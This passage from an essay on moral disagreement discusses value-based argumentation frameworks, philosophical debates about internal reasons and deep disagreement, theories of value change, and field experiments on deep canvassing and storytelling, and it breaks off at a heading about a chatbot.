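The opponent first objects that taking the insulin would cost Carla money. To answer this, the two of them have to rank Hal's life above Carla's wealth. The opponent then objects that compensation would cost Hal money, so they have to rank Carla's life above Hal's wealth. No objections remain, and they have agreed without deciding whose life matters more. People seem to settle disputes more like this than by comparing two complete rankings.

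The method can also reveal a factual disagreement. If Hal has no money, Coleman thinks he should not take the insulin, while Christie thinks he still may. In the dialogues, Coleman's position ranks Carla's life above Hal's wealth and includes the claim that Carla has no money, while Christie's ranks Hal's life above Carla's wealth and includes the claim that Carla does have money.

Bench-Capon and colleagues conclude that the two men disagree about whose interests to favour. But one person could easily hold both preferences, whereas Carla either has money or doesn't. If she does, she can buy more insulin, and the argument that Hal should leave hers alone to protect her life fails under every ranking of values in this version.

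### Strict rankings and fixed labels

A ranking gives the order of a person's values but not how much more one matters than another. In this model, an argument for a lower-ranked value never defeats an argument for a higher-ranked one, no matter how many such arguments there are or how much is at stake. In the weight model, several smaller considerations can together match or outweigh a larger one, as when fairness and clean air exactly balanced Ben's concern for driving.

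One of Atkinson and Bench-Capon's examples shows how awkward this can be. A government wants to reduce road deaths and can either install speed cameras, which intrude on privacy, or educate drivers, which costs money. The government will accept the loss of privacy to save lives but can't afford the education, so its budget has to rank above life in the model. That ranking leads to the choice of cameras, but it would also let an objection based on cost defeat a scheme that saved a thousand lives for a pound.

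Ranking an argument low is also different from treating it as irrelevant. *Choosing the Lens* (2026) gives an example in which leaving out one perspective leads to a pattern of acceptance that no ranking can produce, whichever values the arguments promote.

The model also assumes that everyone agrees on which value each argument promotes. Bench-Capon's own treatment of Hal and Carla suggests that this is often doubtful. In his 2003 version the argument for compensation promoted property, but in the 2007 version it was meant to protect Carla's life.

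Lawyers can face the same difficulty. In an English case of 1707 that Atkinson and Bench-Capon discuss, Keeble lured ducks to a pond he rented so that he could shoot and sell them. A rival maliciously frightened them away with guns. The court found for Keeble. Some scholars think the best argument for him was that he was doing economically valuable work, and others think it was that he was on his own land. They accept the same result but connect it with different values, which could matter a great deal in a later case.

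Ana and Ben could similarly disagree about freedom to drive. Ben might think the charge restricts it, while Ana thinks emptier roads would make drivers freer. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) allows for this by letting people differ about how far something promotes or violates a value, much as they can about its effects. It also lets each person set their own level of tolerance for each value. The group accepts only the arguments that hold up in every member's version of the dispute.

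None of this explains where a ranking comes from. The dialogues can find a ranking that supports what Ben already wants to accept, but they don't show why he wants to accept it or what would make him care about something else. Atkinson and Bench-Capon acknowledge that a persuader may have to change the listener's ranking before she can win the argument. They describe a system by Sanjay Modgil in which an argument can attack an attack. In this system, "life matters more than property" can block the property objection to Hal's taking the insulin. But "property matters more than life" attacks that claim, and the system again uses the audience's ranking to decide between them.

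## Whether some disagreements are beyond argument

Suppose Ana has corrected all of Ben's mistakes about the congestion charge, shown him how it affects everything he cares about and pointed out every inconsistency in his views. He still cares far more about driving than about clean air and still opposes the charge. Some philosophers think further argument can't help her at this point, while others doubt that anyone ever reaches it.

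### A dilemma about premises

In *Persuasive Argument and Disagreements of Principle* (1981), Eric Dayton sets out, in order to attack it, the usual argument that reason can settle disagreements of fact but not of principle. On this view, an argument can rationally persuade someone only if she already accepts its premises. Suppose she rejects a principle, such as that people have a duty to help strangers abroad. She will reject any argument that uses the principle as a premise, and without that premise the conclusion doesn't follow.

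Dayton replies that this would make far too much unresolvable, because people can disagree about principles in almost any field of knowledge.

We can test Dayton's reply on a dispute about facts. Ana tells Ben that the air on his street is dirty and shows him readings from a monitor. Ben says monitors are unreliable. She answers that this one agrees with laboratory tests, and he says he doesn't trust laboratories either. If he rejects every principle that would connect a reading with the state of the air, no reading can persuade him. Dayton is right that the dilemma isn't unique to ethics. The dilemma shows that people need some principle in common, whatever they are arguing about, but it doesn't show that they lack one when they argue about values.

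A defender of the limit could accept this and say that disputes about the basic principles of evidence are also beyond argument, but rarer. They may be rarer because ignoring evidence can have bad consequences for the person who does it. Someone who ignores all the evidence that petrol is poisonous may drink some and become ill, while someone who cares too little about strangers need not suffer any similar consequence.

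A worse problem is that the dilemma rests on the assumption that premises can support a principle only by including it. Premises can entail a principle that nobody has noticed. People also accept a principle because it explains many separate judgments better than the alternatives do, much as scientists accept a theory. Dayton adds in a note that inference takes time, so a person can begin an argument thinking its conclusion is false and end up believing it.

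This leaves the person whose existing views don't support the principle even indirectly. Could he still have a reason to accept it?

### Williams on internal reasons

In *Internal and external reasons*, written in the 1970s, Bernard Williams argued that what a person has reason to do depends on what already motivates him. He later wrote that someone has a reason to do something only if there is a "sound deliberative route" to it from his existing motives, a wording Queloz (2024) adopts in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*. Williams called such reasons *internal*, as opposed to *external* reasons, which would apply to a person whatever his motives were.

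People can be wrong about their internal reasons. In one of Williams's examples, a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. He thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he doesn't, because his desire to drink it depends on that mistake. A person can also have a reason without knowing it, if some fact he hasn't learned would move him to act.

For Williams, deliberation includes much more than finding the means to an end. It also includes working out how to fit two aims into one week, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, and deciding what would count as an entertaining evening. Imagination is part of it too. A man who wants some change may lose the desire once he pictures what it would be like, perhaps with someone else's help, and imagination can also create new desires. Deliberation can start from many kinds of motives, including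 loyalties, projects, emotional habits and dispositions to judge things good or bad, and they need not be selfish. So Ana would still be appealing to Ben's internal reasons if she helped him imagine a child's asthma attack and he came to care about the air as a result.

Williams's main example comes from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family want him to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist, however carefully he thought about it. Even if his family knew this, they would still insist that there was a reason for him to join.

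Williams asks what they could mean. A reason must be something that could explain why a person acts, and family honour can't explain anything Owen does while he is indifferent to it. If he came to believe that it was a reason to enlist, he would then have a motive. But his family might have won him over with a moving speech, which wouldn't show that he had been overlooking a reason. To show that, he would have to reach the belief by deliberating correctly. But he has to deliberate from something he already cares about, and if doing so led him to enlist, he had an internal reason all along.

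Williams concludes that the family can sensibly call someone like Owen inconsiderate or selfish, or say that things would be nicer if he felt differently. But if they call him irrational after they stop claiming that his own motives give him a reason to do what they want, Williams thinks they are bluffing. He suspects people rarely give up that claim. When a patient says he doesn't care about his health and we tell him he has a reason to take his medicine, we usually think that at some level he wants to be well.

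A claim that someone has a reason can also begin as a bluff and become true. Queloz describes a suggestion by Williams, which Miranda Fricker has developed, that a speaker may say someone has a reason in the hope of giving him one. If Owen wants his family's respect, learning what they expect of him might give him a motive he lacked before.

Most of us don't consult our own motives before we help someone. Queloz argues that Williams's view is compatible with this and doesn't make people self-absorbed. Someone who believes that every human being deserves equal consideration needs a disposition to be moved by that thought, but he doesn't have to think about the disposition, just as people need eyes to see but don't see their own eyes.

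Williams admitted that nobody can say exactly where rational thought ends and inspiration or conversion begins. He was happy with this vagueness, but it makes the limit he set on argument hard to locate. If we count more kinds of imaginative change as deliberation, then deliberation can reach more people, but it less resembles what most people would call argument.

### McDowell and Korsgaard

John McDowell (1995), in *Might there be external reasons?*, replied that a person may need something like conversion to see a reason that was there all along. Reasoning from their earlier motives might not have led them to it, but after the conversion they see the matter correctly. *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion* illustrates differences in outlook with a drawing that one person sees as a rabbit and another as a duck. Someone can come to see the duck without learning anything new about the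 lines.

It is hard to tell a conversion that improves someone's view from one that distorts it. If Owen enlisted after his family's speech, they would say that he had finally understood what honour requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, McDowell's standard is what an ideally virtuous person would be moved to do. But Owen and his family disagree about what a virtuous person would do, so neither can use that standard to persuade the other. External reasons may exist, as McDowell holds, and still be no help in an argument with someone who can't see them.

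In *Skepticism about practical reason*, Korsgaard (1986) objects to the way philosophers like Williams argue from motivation. A man might want to live but be too frightened of needles to accept an injection that would save him. He still has a reason to accept it, but his fear keeps him from acting on it. Likewise, if reason required people to respect one another, someone who felt no inclination to do so would be less than fully rational. Korsgaard therefore argues that doubts about whether reason can motivate us depend on an earlier doubt about whether it requires anything in particular.

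*The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* interprets Williams as closer to Korsgaard. On this reading, believing that something is a reason for you means believing that it explains why you would act if you deliberated soundly. Williams and Korsgaard would then disagree mainly about what sound deliberation involves. Korsgaard's objection seems correct, but it doesn't give Ana an argument. To give her one, someone has to show what reason requires, and Hare's attempt to do this faced the problem of the fanatic.

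### The coherent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who is perfectly coherent and thinks he has good reason to torture people for fun. If we suppose that he also knows all the facts, nobody can change his mind by correcting a false belief or exposing an inconsistency. Hare's fanatic makes a moral judgment and accepts it even if he would be its victim, but this Caligula needn't make moral judgments at all.

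Gibbard raised the case in a 1999 discussion of Korsgaard's lectures. It is also a problem for Sharon Street, who thinks that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from her own judgments about what is worth doing. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* explains Street's view with examples adapted from her work. A woman who thinks she must get to Rome immediately has a reason to take a plane, even if she hasn't realised that nothing else will get her there in time. Another woman thinks she should eat a bowl of chili and that she should live a long and healthy life, but the chili contains nuts, to which she is allergic. She has reason not to eat it, because she holds the judgment about living a long life much more deeply.

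On Street's view, ordinary people can be badly mistaken about their reasons when their judgments conflict with values they hold more deeply. Caligula is not mistaken on this view in thinking he has reason to torture people, because none of his deeper values count against it. The view has a similar problem with someone who sees no reason to save a drowning child even though he would lose nothing by doing so, because it is unclear whether he has a reason to.

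Street defends people like this in a paper about Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on another day. Part of her method is to imagine such a person in detail. Richard Chappell discusses one of her versions in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). In this version, the man's preferences change at midnight, and he regrets having booked a painful operation for that Tuesday. His earlier self would then have to plot against his Tuesday self, which seems more like a conflict between two people than a mistake by one. Chappell objects that the example can be understood another way.

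A commenter on the philosophy blog exapologist (2013) understands Street to be separating moral reasons from reasons overall. On this reading, Street could say that torture is morally wrong and still deny that Caligula is mistaken about what he has most reason to do. Many people would find that hard to accept. *Subjectivism and moral authority* asks whether such a view can explain the authority morality seems to have, even over people who enjoy cruelty, and expects some readers not to mind giving that authority up.

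Whether Street is right that Caligula has no reason to stop makes little difference to anyone trying to persuade him. Even if he has one, nobody can get him to see it, so his subjects should try to disarm him in either case.

Real tyrants are probably less coherent. The historical Caligula presumably wanted to stay alive, and officers of his own guard killed him, so he had an internal reason to treat at least some people better. But that reason would have been prudential, and might not have led him to care about anyone he could safely hurt.

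### Whether informed people would converge

Michael Smith and Derek Parfit hoped that people would agree under ideal conditions. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that when we say there is a reason to do something, we mean that fully rational people would all want it done. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit suggested that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew the relevant facts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free from distorting influences.

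A lot depends on which conditions count as ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists several that philosophers have used to define what a person has reason to do. The last column of the table addresses whether a coherent Caligula could meet them and go on torturing people.

| Condition | Philosopher | Could Caligula meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Having full information, or at least no relevant false beliefs | Smith | Yes |
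| Having completed "cognitive psychotherapy" or reached reflective equilibrium | Brandt | Probably |
| Being vividly aware of everything relevant | Darwall | Only if vividly imagining his victims' pain didn't put him off |
| Deliberating faultlessly from existing motives | Williams | Yes |
| Being practically rational | Korsgaard | It depends on what rationality requires |
| Being ideally virtuous | McDowell | No |

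The prediction that people would agree about morality under ideal conditions is bold if those conditions include only knowledge and consistency, but much less so if they include virtue, because we already expect virtuous people to condemn torture. Parfit's condition that people be free of distorting influences raises a similar problem. If someone blamed every remaining disagreement on a distortion, no disagreement could count against the prediction, so we would need a way to identify distortions without looking at people's conclusions.

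History offers some evidence for convergence. Slavery was once legal in much of the world, and no government now defends it. But countries also copy and conquer one another, so their governments did not all reach this view independently. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if societies with little contact had reached the same conclusion after similar arguments.

Researchers could also take people on both sides of an issue, correct their factual mistakes and give them a long time to reflect. The gap between Ana and Ben shrank when he learned that low earners would gain. If the gaps between most such pairs kept shrinking after they agreed on the facts, that would support Smith and Parfit, and if the shrinking stopped there, it would count against them. The researchers would have to make sure that people weren't just going along with the majority or giving in because they were tired of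 arguing. Most experiments on persuasion give people an hour or less to think, which is far too short for this test.

Brian Leiter took the long-running disagreement among moral philosophers as evidence that even ideal reasoners would not converge on the same moral views. Parfit argued that the best versions of Kantian, contractualist and consequentialist ethics do agree, and compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain from different sides. Philosophers also earn their reputations partly by disagreeing with one another, so they may be less like ideal reasoners than they seem.

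Even if all human beings would agree, that might only be because they have similar natures. Their agreement would be enough for Ana, who only has to argue with human beings, but Smith's claim covers every fully rational agent, and no study of human beings could show that a coherent Caligula is impossible.

### Fogelin's deep disagreements

Many people have argued about abortion without resolving their disagreement. Robert Fogelin, in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), thought this was sometimes because the conditions for argument didn't exist.

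Fogelin began with two people deciding which shop to visit first. One wants to pick up the fish last, and the other says that the ice cream would melt. They can argue about this because they both know the roads and both prefer fresh fish and frozen ice cream. People also need shared ways of settling disputes. If two baseball fans disagree about how many triples a player hit, they can look it up in the record book, and Fogelin thought it was a waste of time to talk to someone who wasn't convinced by it.

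In a *deep disagreement*, the parties clash over principles that people usually take for granted when they argue. A disagreement can be heated or endless without being deep, because one person may be pig-headed. Fogelin pointed out that calling someone pig-headed assumes they have heard reasons they ought to find compelling. In a deep disagreement, both people may be unbiased, consistent and careful.

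People who disagree about abortion can agree on when a fetus develops a heartbeat, and even on the sanctity of human life, but still disagree about the moral status of the fetus. Fogelin doubted that discussing this directly would help. The claim that a fetus is a person may come from a belief in the soul, which rests on revelation and is part of a whole religious way of life.

Fogelin's other example is racial quotas. Opponents call them unfair because they burden individuals who never gained from discrimination and help some who never suffered from it. Supporters reply that people suffered discrimination as members of a group, so one group can have a claim against another. Both sides might accept the same history and statistics and still disagree about whether groups can have moral claims. Fogelin saw no way to decide between the two positions, and quoted Wittgenstein's remark that "at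 the end of reasons comes persuasion".

The second example seems less hopeless than he thought. He says in a note that, in his experience, everyone sees some force in the arguments from individual rights, so supporters of quotas already share part of their opponents' outlook. Opponents may share part of the supporters' outlook too. Many of them presumably think a country should honour a treaty signed before any of its present citizens were born. If so, they accept that a group can owe something its individual members did nothing to incur. They might reply that treaties are different, but the two sides would then have something to argue about.

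Scott Aikin and Robert Talisse make a more general reply in *Deep Disagreements*. Two people who disagree about whether birds fly must have roughly the same idea of birds and flying, or they are only talking past each other. Aikin and Talisse conclude that people who really disagree always have enough in common to begin resolving their dispute. This goes too far, because people can understand a claim without agreeing on how to test it. The two sides in the abortion debate understand each other well enough to know that they disagree about the fetus, but that doesn't give them a way to settle the disagreement.

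Aikin and Talisse test their optimism on a far-right movement whose members think universities and the press have brainwashed everyone else. They point out that anyone can make this accusation, and that people who make it can't easily show they haven't been brainwashed themselves. Both sides therefore have to defend their views from the beginning. Aikin and Talisse admit this leaves a stalemate, though they think the two sides could keep looking for evidence.

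They are more convincing about what arguing can do over time. People who keep exchanging reasons may create common ground, and even if they never agree, they may come to see each other as reasonable. Dana Phillips (2008), in *Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument*, adds that people often change their beliefs slowly. Phillips compares a belief to a loose tooth, which may need weeks of wiggling before it comes out. An argument that seems to have failed may therefore have weakened the belief.

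Phillips also argues that people need shared commitments about how to argue, such as defending a claim when someone challenges it, speaking sincerely and responding rationally to evidence. They don't need shared beliefs about the subject in dispute. A baseball fan can reasonably question the record book if he has found many errors in the publisher's other books, and his friend should listen. This answers Fogelin's example well, but people who share a commitment to respond rationally to evidence may still disagree about what counts as evidence. Wittgenstein imagined people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist. They could sincerely promise to follow the evidence while counting the oracle's answers as evidence.

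Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, agrees with Fogelin that unresolvable disagreements are possible but thinks that a single proposition can cause one, without a clash between whole ways of life. Popa (2022), in *On the rational resolution of (deep) disagreements*, denies that deep disagreements differ in kind from ordinary ones. Dale Turner and Larry Wright distinguish two claims that Fogelin conflates: that argument can't resolve a dispute, and that nothing rational can. For example, someone might change her mind about disability for good reasons after years of caring for a disabled son, even though no argument had persuaded her.

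According to the *Equal Weight View*, which some philosophers hold, if you disagree with someone who is as well informed and as good at reasoning as you are, you should give her opinion as much weight as your own. *Deep Disagreements and Rational Resolution* (2021) explains that this would make deep disagreements between such equals resolvable. If one is 90% sure that groups can have moral claims and the other is 10% sure, both should move to about 50%. They would then agree only that they don't know, and they would still have to decide what to do about quotas. People in a deep disagreement may also doubt, for the same reasons they disagree, that the other person is their equal on the subject.

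Fogelin conceded that deep disagreements need not be common. Adams (2005), in *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*, asks how the parties could tell that they were in one. Two people who have failed to find common ground after an hour may just have looked in the wrong places. The Gallup question about deterrence had a similar problem, because ruling out one fact didn't rule out the others. Aikin and Talisse think it is worse to give up on someone who would have listened to reasons than to go on too long with someone who wouldn't, which seems right when there is time to keep arguing.

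### What people do when argument fails

Often there isn't time to resolve a disagreement by argument. Phillips imagines two doctors with very different views on medical ethics who have only minutes to decide how to treat a patient. They might need hours to work through their differences, so they have to decide some other way.

Castro (2021), in *Argumentation and Persistent Disagreement*, calls a disagreement *persistent* if persuasive argument probably can't resolve it. The category is useful because people can plan for argument to fail without first proving that agreement is impossible. For example, people who share very little else can take a vote if they agree on who should vote and on accepting the result.

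They can also compromise. *Deep Disagreement as a Challenge for Democratic Education* (2025) reports that scholars who study how schools prepare citizens for democracy increasingly see deep disagreement as a challenge, and that some have called for a fundamental rethink of their field. The paper suggests that people should learn to compromise. Compromise works best when the thing in dispute comes in degrees. Ana and Ben could settle on half the proposed fee, but a couple who disagree about having children have no halfway option.

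Candiotto and Kiš (2026) discuss couples like this in *Participatory sense-making in deep disagreements*, using the film *We Live in Time* as a case study. They think these disagreements resist argument because they come from deep differences in what matters to each person's life, not merely from missing evidence or bad reasoning. They suggest that a couple can gradually turn the disagreement into new meanings over a shared life. A film can show what this might look like but not how often it happens, and many couples presumably separate instead.

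People sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called these *incompletely theorised agreements* in the 1990s. One person may want to protect an endangered species because she thinks animals have rights, another because it might be a source of medicines, and a third because he thinks God made it. All three can support the same law. Judges on the same court often agree on who should win a case but disagree about the general theory that explains the result. Sunstein thought this helped people live together, because they could make decisions without attacking one another's deepest convictions. He also described the reverse, in which people agree on an abstract principle, such as free speech, but disagree about what it requires. The two audiences in Bench-Capon's model reached an agreement of the first kind when both accepted that Hal could take the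 insulin.

Ana and Ben could do the same. Once Ben learns that low earners will gain from the charge and that emptier roads would give him more evenings with his children, his support is 3 and Ana's is 12. They can both vote for the charge, even though she gives clean air a weight of 9 and he gives it a weight of 1.

Such an agreement may not extend to the next decision. When the city proposes its ban on wood-burning stoves, Ana supports it at 9 − 4 = 5, and Ben opposes it at 1 − 4 = −3. They agreed on the charge without settling how much clean air matters, so they can still disagree about stoves. If the city exempted low earners, the ban would no longer hurt them, and Ana's support would be 9 and Ben's would be 1, before counting the extra smoke the exemption would allow. That smoke would reduce both numbers a little, but Ana and Ben could agree again without changing how much they care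 about clean air.

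## How experience, stories and conversation change values

Ana and Ben found a version of the stove ban they could both support, though Ben still cared very little about clean air. Suppose he now starts cycling to work because a colleague does. After a few months he minds the fumes on the main road, first for his own sake and then for the people who live there, and the weight he gives clean air rises from 1 to 9. He already knew that traffic makes the air dirty, and nobody has refuted anything he believed.

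Changes like this are common, and new parents often describe much larger ones. It is less clear whether such changes can be rational. Ben can check the premises of an argument Ana gives him, but cycling gave him none to check. If his colleague had kept horses, he might have come to care about bridleways instead.

### Aspiration

The philosopher Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people can acquire values rationally, by working towards them before they fully understand them. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. She may still find it dull, so she needs another motive to keep listening, such as a good grade or a treat at the end of the symphony.

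These motives don't explain everything the student does. A student who wanted only the grade would be happy to get it without hearing any music, but this student would feel cheated. Callard says the student acts on a *proleptic reason*, meaning that she acts in anticipation of a value she can't yet properly appreciate. She knows that her present reasons are a poor substitute for the ones she hopes to have later.

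Bernard Williams held that people's reasons must be reachable from motives they already have. A defender of his view could say that the student's wish to love music is such a motive. Callard thinks the wish can't justify all the effort the student puts in, because the student doesn't yet know what she is wishing for. But people often act sensibly on vague wishes. A man can have good reason to spend a year looking for work he would enjoy without knowing what that work will be.

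Callard also addresses a dilemma about changing one's own values. If a new value follows from an old one, nothing fundamental has changed, and if it doesn't, the person seems to have no reason to adopt it. She argues that the later value makes sense of the earlier steps toward it. The student's first attempts to listen, for example, are attempts at something she will do well only once she loves music.

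This is persuasive when the value is worth having, but it can also describe a man who joins a cult. He may start from borrowed motives, trust people who say they can see something he can't, and find the group's way of life more natural every month. His later devotion also makes sense of his early efforts. McDowell's account of conversion has the same problem.

Aspiration also requires wanting to change. If Ben already suspects he is missing something, Ana can encourage him to find out what it is. If he is content as he is, Callard's account gives her no argument to use on him, though she could still invite him for a bike ride.

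### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul is more doubtful that people can rationally choose to become someone with different values. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches people something they couldn't have learned without it, such as what a durian tastes like. It is *personally transformative* if it changes what they fundamentally care about. Having a child is often both. In one of her examples, you have the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and love it, but they tell you that no human can understand what it is like.

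The standard theory of choice requires you to assign a utility to each outcome. Paul argues that you can't do this for life as a vampire by imagining it, because you don't know what it would be like. Your preferences might also change so much that becoming one looks bad beforehand and good afterwards, or the reverse.

Before Ben takes up cycling, a friend offers him a flat in a district without cars. Living there would restrict his driving (−1) and give him clean air (+1). He gives driving a weight of 5 and clean air a weight of 1, so the move scores −5 + 1 = −4. But the residents tell him that they hardly miss driving and couldn't stand the fumes again. If he became like them, with weights of 2 for driving and 9 for clean air, the move would score −2 + 9 = +7. The problem about preferences is whether Ben should use his current weights or the ones he might have after moving.

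In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes making decisions by taking a weighted average of the values of a person's past, present and future selves. If Ben counts his present and future selves equally, the move scores 1.5 and he should take the flat. If he counts his present self three times as much, it scores −1.25 and he should stay where he is. The calculation assumes that a point means the same to him before and after the move. He must still decide how much a future self should count, which is close to the question he started with.

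Critics of Paul also point out that people can learn about unfamiliar lives from those who have lived them. Someone who wants to know whether she would be glad to have children can ask parents, or look at surveys of them. Paul objects that a person who chooses in this way sets aside her own perspective on her future, and suggests that she could instead choose in order to discover what the new life is like and who she would become. But curiosity seems a weak reason for having a child, and it doesn't help anyone choose between two unfamiliar lives.

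The residents' testimony is limited as evidence because their enthusiasm may be a result of the change Ben is wondering about, and those who hated living there have probably moved out. He can still learn something from the residents, especially if he also talks to a few people who left.

Callard thinks Paul focuses too much on the moment of decision. People usually become parents over years, while they look after other people's children and slowly learn what parents care about. Ben could likewise spend a few weekends in the flat before he decides.

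A story shows much less of another life than a weekend does. Williams counted imagination as part of deliberation, so a story that helps someone picture another person's situation accurately could give them a reason they would otherwise have missed. Experiments are needed to find out whether a few minutes of storytelling can change anyone's attitudes for long.

### Conversations on the doorstep

In *deep canvassing*, campaigners knock on people's doors, ask about their experiences and listen without judging. The best-known early study of the method, by LaCour and Green, reported large effects on support for same-sex marriage, but the journal *Science* retracted it in 2015. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla helped expose problems with its data and then ran their own experiment.

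Broockman and Kalla (2016) invited 68,378 voters in the Miami area to take an online survey that seemed unrelated to canvassing. They randomly divided the 1,825 who responded into two groups. Canvassers then visited one group to talk about transgender people and the other to talk about recycling, and 501 people came to the door. Because canvassers visited both groups, the researchers could compare the people who answered the door in one group with those who answered in the other.

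The conversations about transgender people lasted about ten minutes. The canvasser asked for the voter's views on a local law against discrimination, showed a video with arguments on both sides, and asked about a time when others had judged the voter negatively for being different. The canvasser then encouraged the voter to see how that experience was similar to those of transgender people.

Voters who had these conversations rated transgender people about 10 points higher on a 100-point "feeling thermometer" than voters who had talked about recycling. The difference was still there three months later, and it appeared whether or not the canvasser was transgender. For comparison, Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012.

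In the first two follow-up surveys, however, the conversations made no difference to support for the law. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know what "transgender" meant, so they added a definition to the question. Support was then 0.36 points higher, on a scale from −3 to +3, among people who had discussed the subject than in the recycling group. The gap was 0.40 after everyone had watched an advertisement attacking such laws, and 0.30 at three months, though these later results were statistically significant only in one-sided tests.

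Some voters, then, may not have known whom the law was about. The canvassers explained the word, showed voters arguments and asked them to imagine another person's life. Any of these could have changed the voters' attitudes. Broockman and Kalla say they can't be certain that taking another person's perspective was responsible.

### Which part of the conversation matters

Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, tested what exchanging stories adds to argument. In 2018, canvassers in Tennessee and California had one of three kinds of conversation with each of 2,374 voters. In the full conversation, canvassers corrected common misconceptions about unauthorised immigrants, argued for more welcoming policies and exchanged stories with the voter. The canvassers talked about immigrants they knew, and asked the voter about a time when someone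 had shown them compassion when they needed it. The shorter conversation included the corrections and arguments but not the stories. The third was a brief conversation about something else.

Kalla and Broockman also report two experiments on attitudes to transgender people. In one, canvassers visited voters in four cities and showed them a video of a transgender woman describing how a restaurant manager had tried to make her use the men's toilet. Some canvassers also exchanged personal stories with the voters. In the other, canvassers exchanged stories by telephone. The table shows the average effects on attitudes and policy views combined, relative to unrelated conversations.

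| What canvassers added to their arguments | Topic | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories from canvasser and voter | Unauthorised immigrants | 0.08 |
| Nothing | Unauthorised immigrants | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Stories from canvasser and voter, and the video | Transgender people | 0.08 |
| The video only | Transgender people | 0.08 |
| Stories from canvasser and voter, by telephone | Transgender people | 0.04 |

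The effect on attitudes to immigrants was still present about four and a half months later, after a midterm election campaign in which President Trump repeatedly warned voters about a caravan of migrants, but it was small. On average, the share of welcoming policies that people strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%, or one more strong supporter of a typical policy for every 25 people who answered the door. These figures include people who ended the conversation almost at once, so the effect on those who stayed to talk was probably larger. Climate messages had an average effect of the same size in the review by Rode and colleagues, but barely changed support for policies.

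Arguments may still have contributed. Every canvasser who told stories also made arguments, so the stories may have worked by making people willing to listen. The full conversation about immigrants also lasted longer, averaging 11 minutes compared with five. Kalla and Broockman doubt that length explains the difference in effect, because the longer of the two doorstep conversations about transgender people was no more effective than the shorter one.

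Later experiments have narrowed down what these conversations need to include. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) reports three field studies and a survey experiment. In the field studies, hearing about the experiences of someone from the other group was enough, and the conversations worked just as well when canvassers didn't prompt voters to recall a parallel experience of their own.

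A storyteller apparently doesn't have to resemble the listener to persuade them. *Shared demographic characteristics do not reliably facilitate persuasion in interpersonal conversations* combines eight experiments, with 6,139 participants in total, and finds that conversations are not meaningfully more persuasive when the two people are the same age, gender or race.

Deep canvassing sometimes fails, as the early canvassing on abortion did. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes* (2025) reports that a week after the conversations, support for putting fewer people in jail had increased, whether or not the canvassers talked explicitly about racism. But much of the effect disappeared after people heard an opposing message or within six months.

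Kalla and Broockman's measures can't show whether any of these conversations changed people's values. The canvassers who asked about compassion hoped to make voters see it as relevant to immigration. If a voter came to give compassion more weight in general, she should also become more sympathetic to homeless people and prisoners, just as Ben's new concern for clean air changed his view of stoves. But the measures covered only the group that the canvassers had talked about.

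Their later finding fits a change in beliefs at least as well as a change in values. A voter who hears about an immigrant's life may learn that he works two jobs and has a daughter at the local school. She can come to see him more favourably without caring more about hard work or families than before.

Or she may now apply one of her values to more people. Perhaps she has always cared about fairness, but only for people she thinks of as her own, and she now includes this man. If she had left him out because she thought he was dangerous, the story corrected a belief. But if she never doubted that he was harmless and hard-working, and left him out because he was a foreigner, it is more natural to say that what she cares about has changed.

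### Facts and personal experiences

A cleaner test measures the relevant belief separately. Adida, Lo and colleagues did this in *When hearts meet minds*, in studies with nearly 15,000 Americans. They first found that people underestimate how much security vetting refugees go through, and that those who think the vetting is light are less willing to admit refugees. They then gave some people the facts about vetting, others the story of a Muslim refugee from Somalia, and others both.

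| | Facts about vetting | Refugee's story | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief about vetting | More accurate | No clear change | More accurate |
| Warmth towards refugees | No effect | Increased | Increased |
| Support for admitting more refugees | May have fallen | Increased | Increased |
| Writing a letter in support of refugees | No effect | Increased | Increased |

Only the facts corrected the belief, and only the story made people warmer. People who received both showed both effects, but neither the facts nor the story made the other more effective. The story also seemed to prevent the facts from reducing support for admitting refugees.

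This supports the claim that a story can change attitudes without correcting the misconception that seems to lie behind them, and it is better evidence for that than the canvassing studies. But it doesn't show that anyone's values changed, because Adida and colleagues measured only one belief. The story may have changed others, such as how much refugees have suffered or how grateful they would be for help. Brandt had the same difficulty ruling out other beliefs when he studied the Hopi.

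Emily Kubin and colleagues compared facts with personal experiences as ways of winning an opponent's respect in 15 studies, published in 2021 as *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts*. People on the left and right expected facts to win them more respect, but they respected opponents more when those opponents supported their views with personal experiences rather than facts, particularly experiences of harm. The evidence included conversations about guns, comments on YouTube videos about abortion, and 137 interviews from Fox News and CNN.

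Kubin and colleagues suggest that experiences of harm make an opponent seem rational, because anyone can understand wanting to avoid being hurt. If someone opposes gun control because a gun once saved her from an intruder, a listener may conclude that her view makes sense for her. Listeners were also less likely to doubt a personal experience than a statistic in a moral dispute.

A supporter of gun control who hears an opponent describe her own experience may come to respect her more. This changes his beliefs about her, but he may still support gun control as strongly as before, and his values may not have changed. His respect might help later arguments, since people learn more readily from someone they take seriously. But one person's experience is poor evidence about a policy, because a man whose neighbour was killed with a gun could tell an equally true story for gun control.

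### A chatbot told to shift moral judgments

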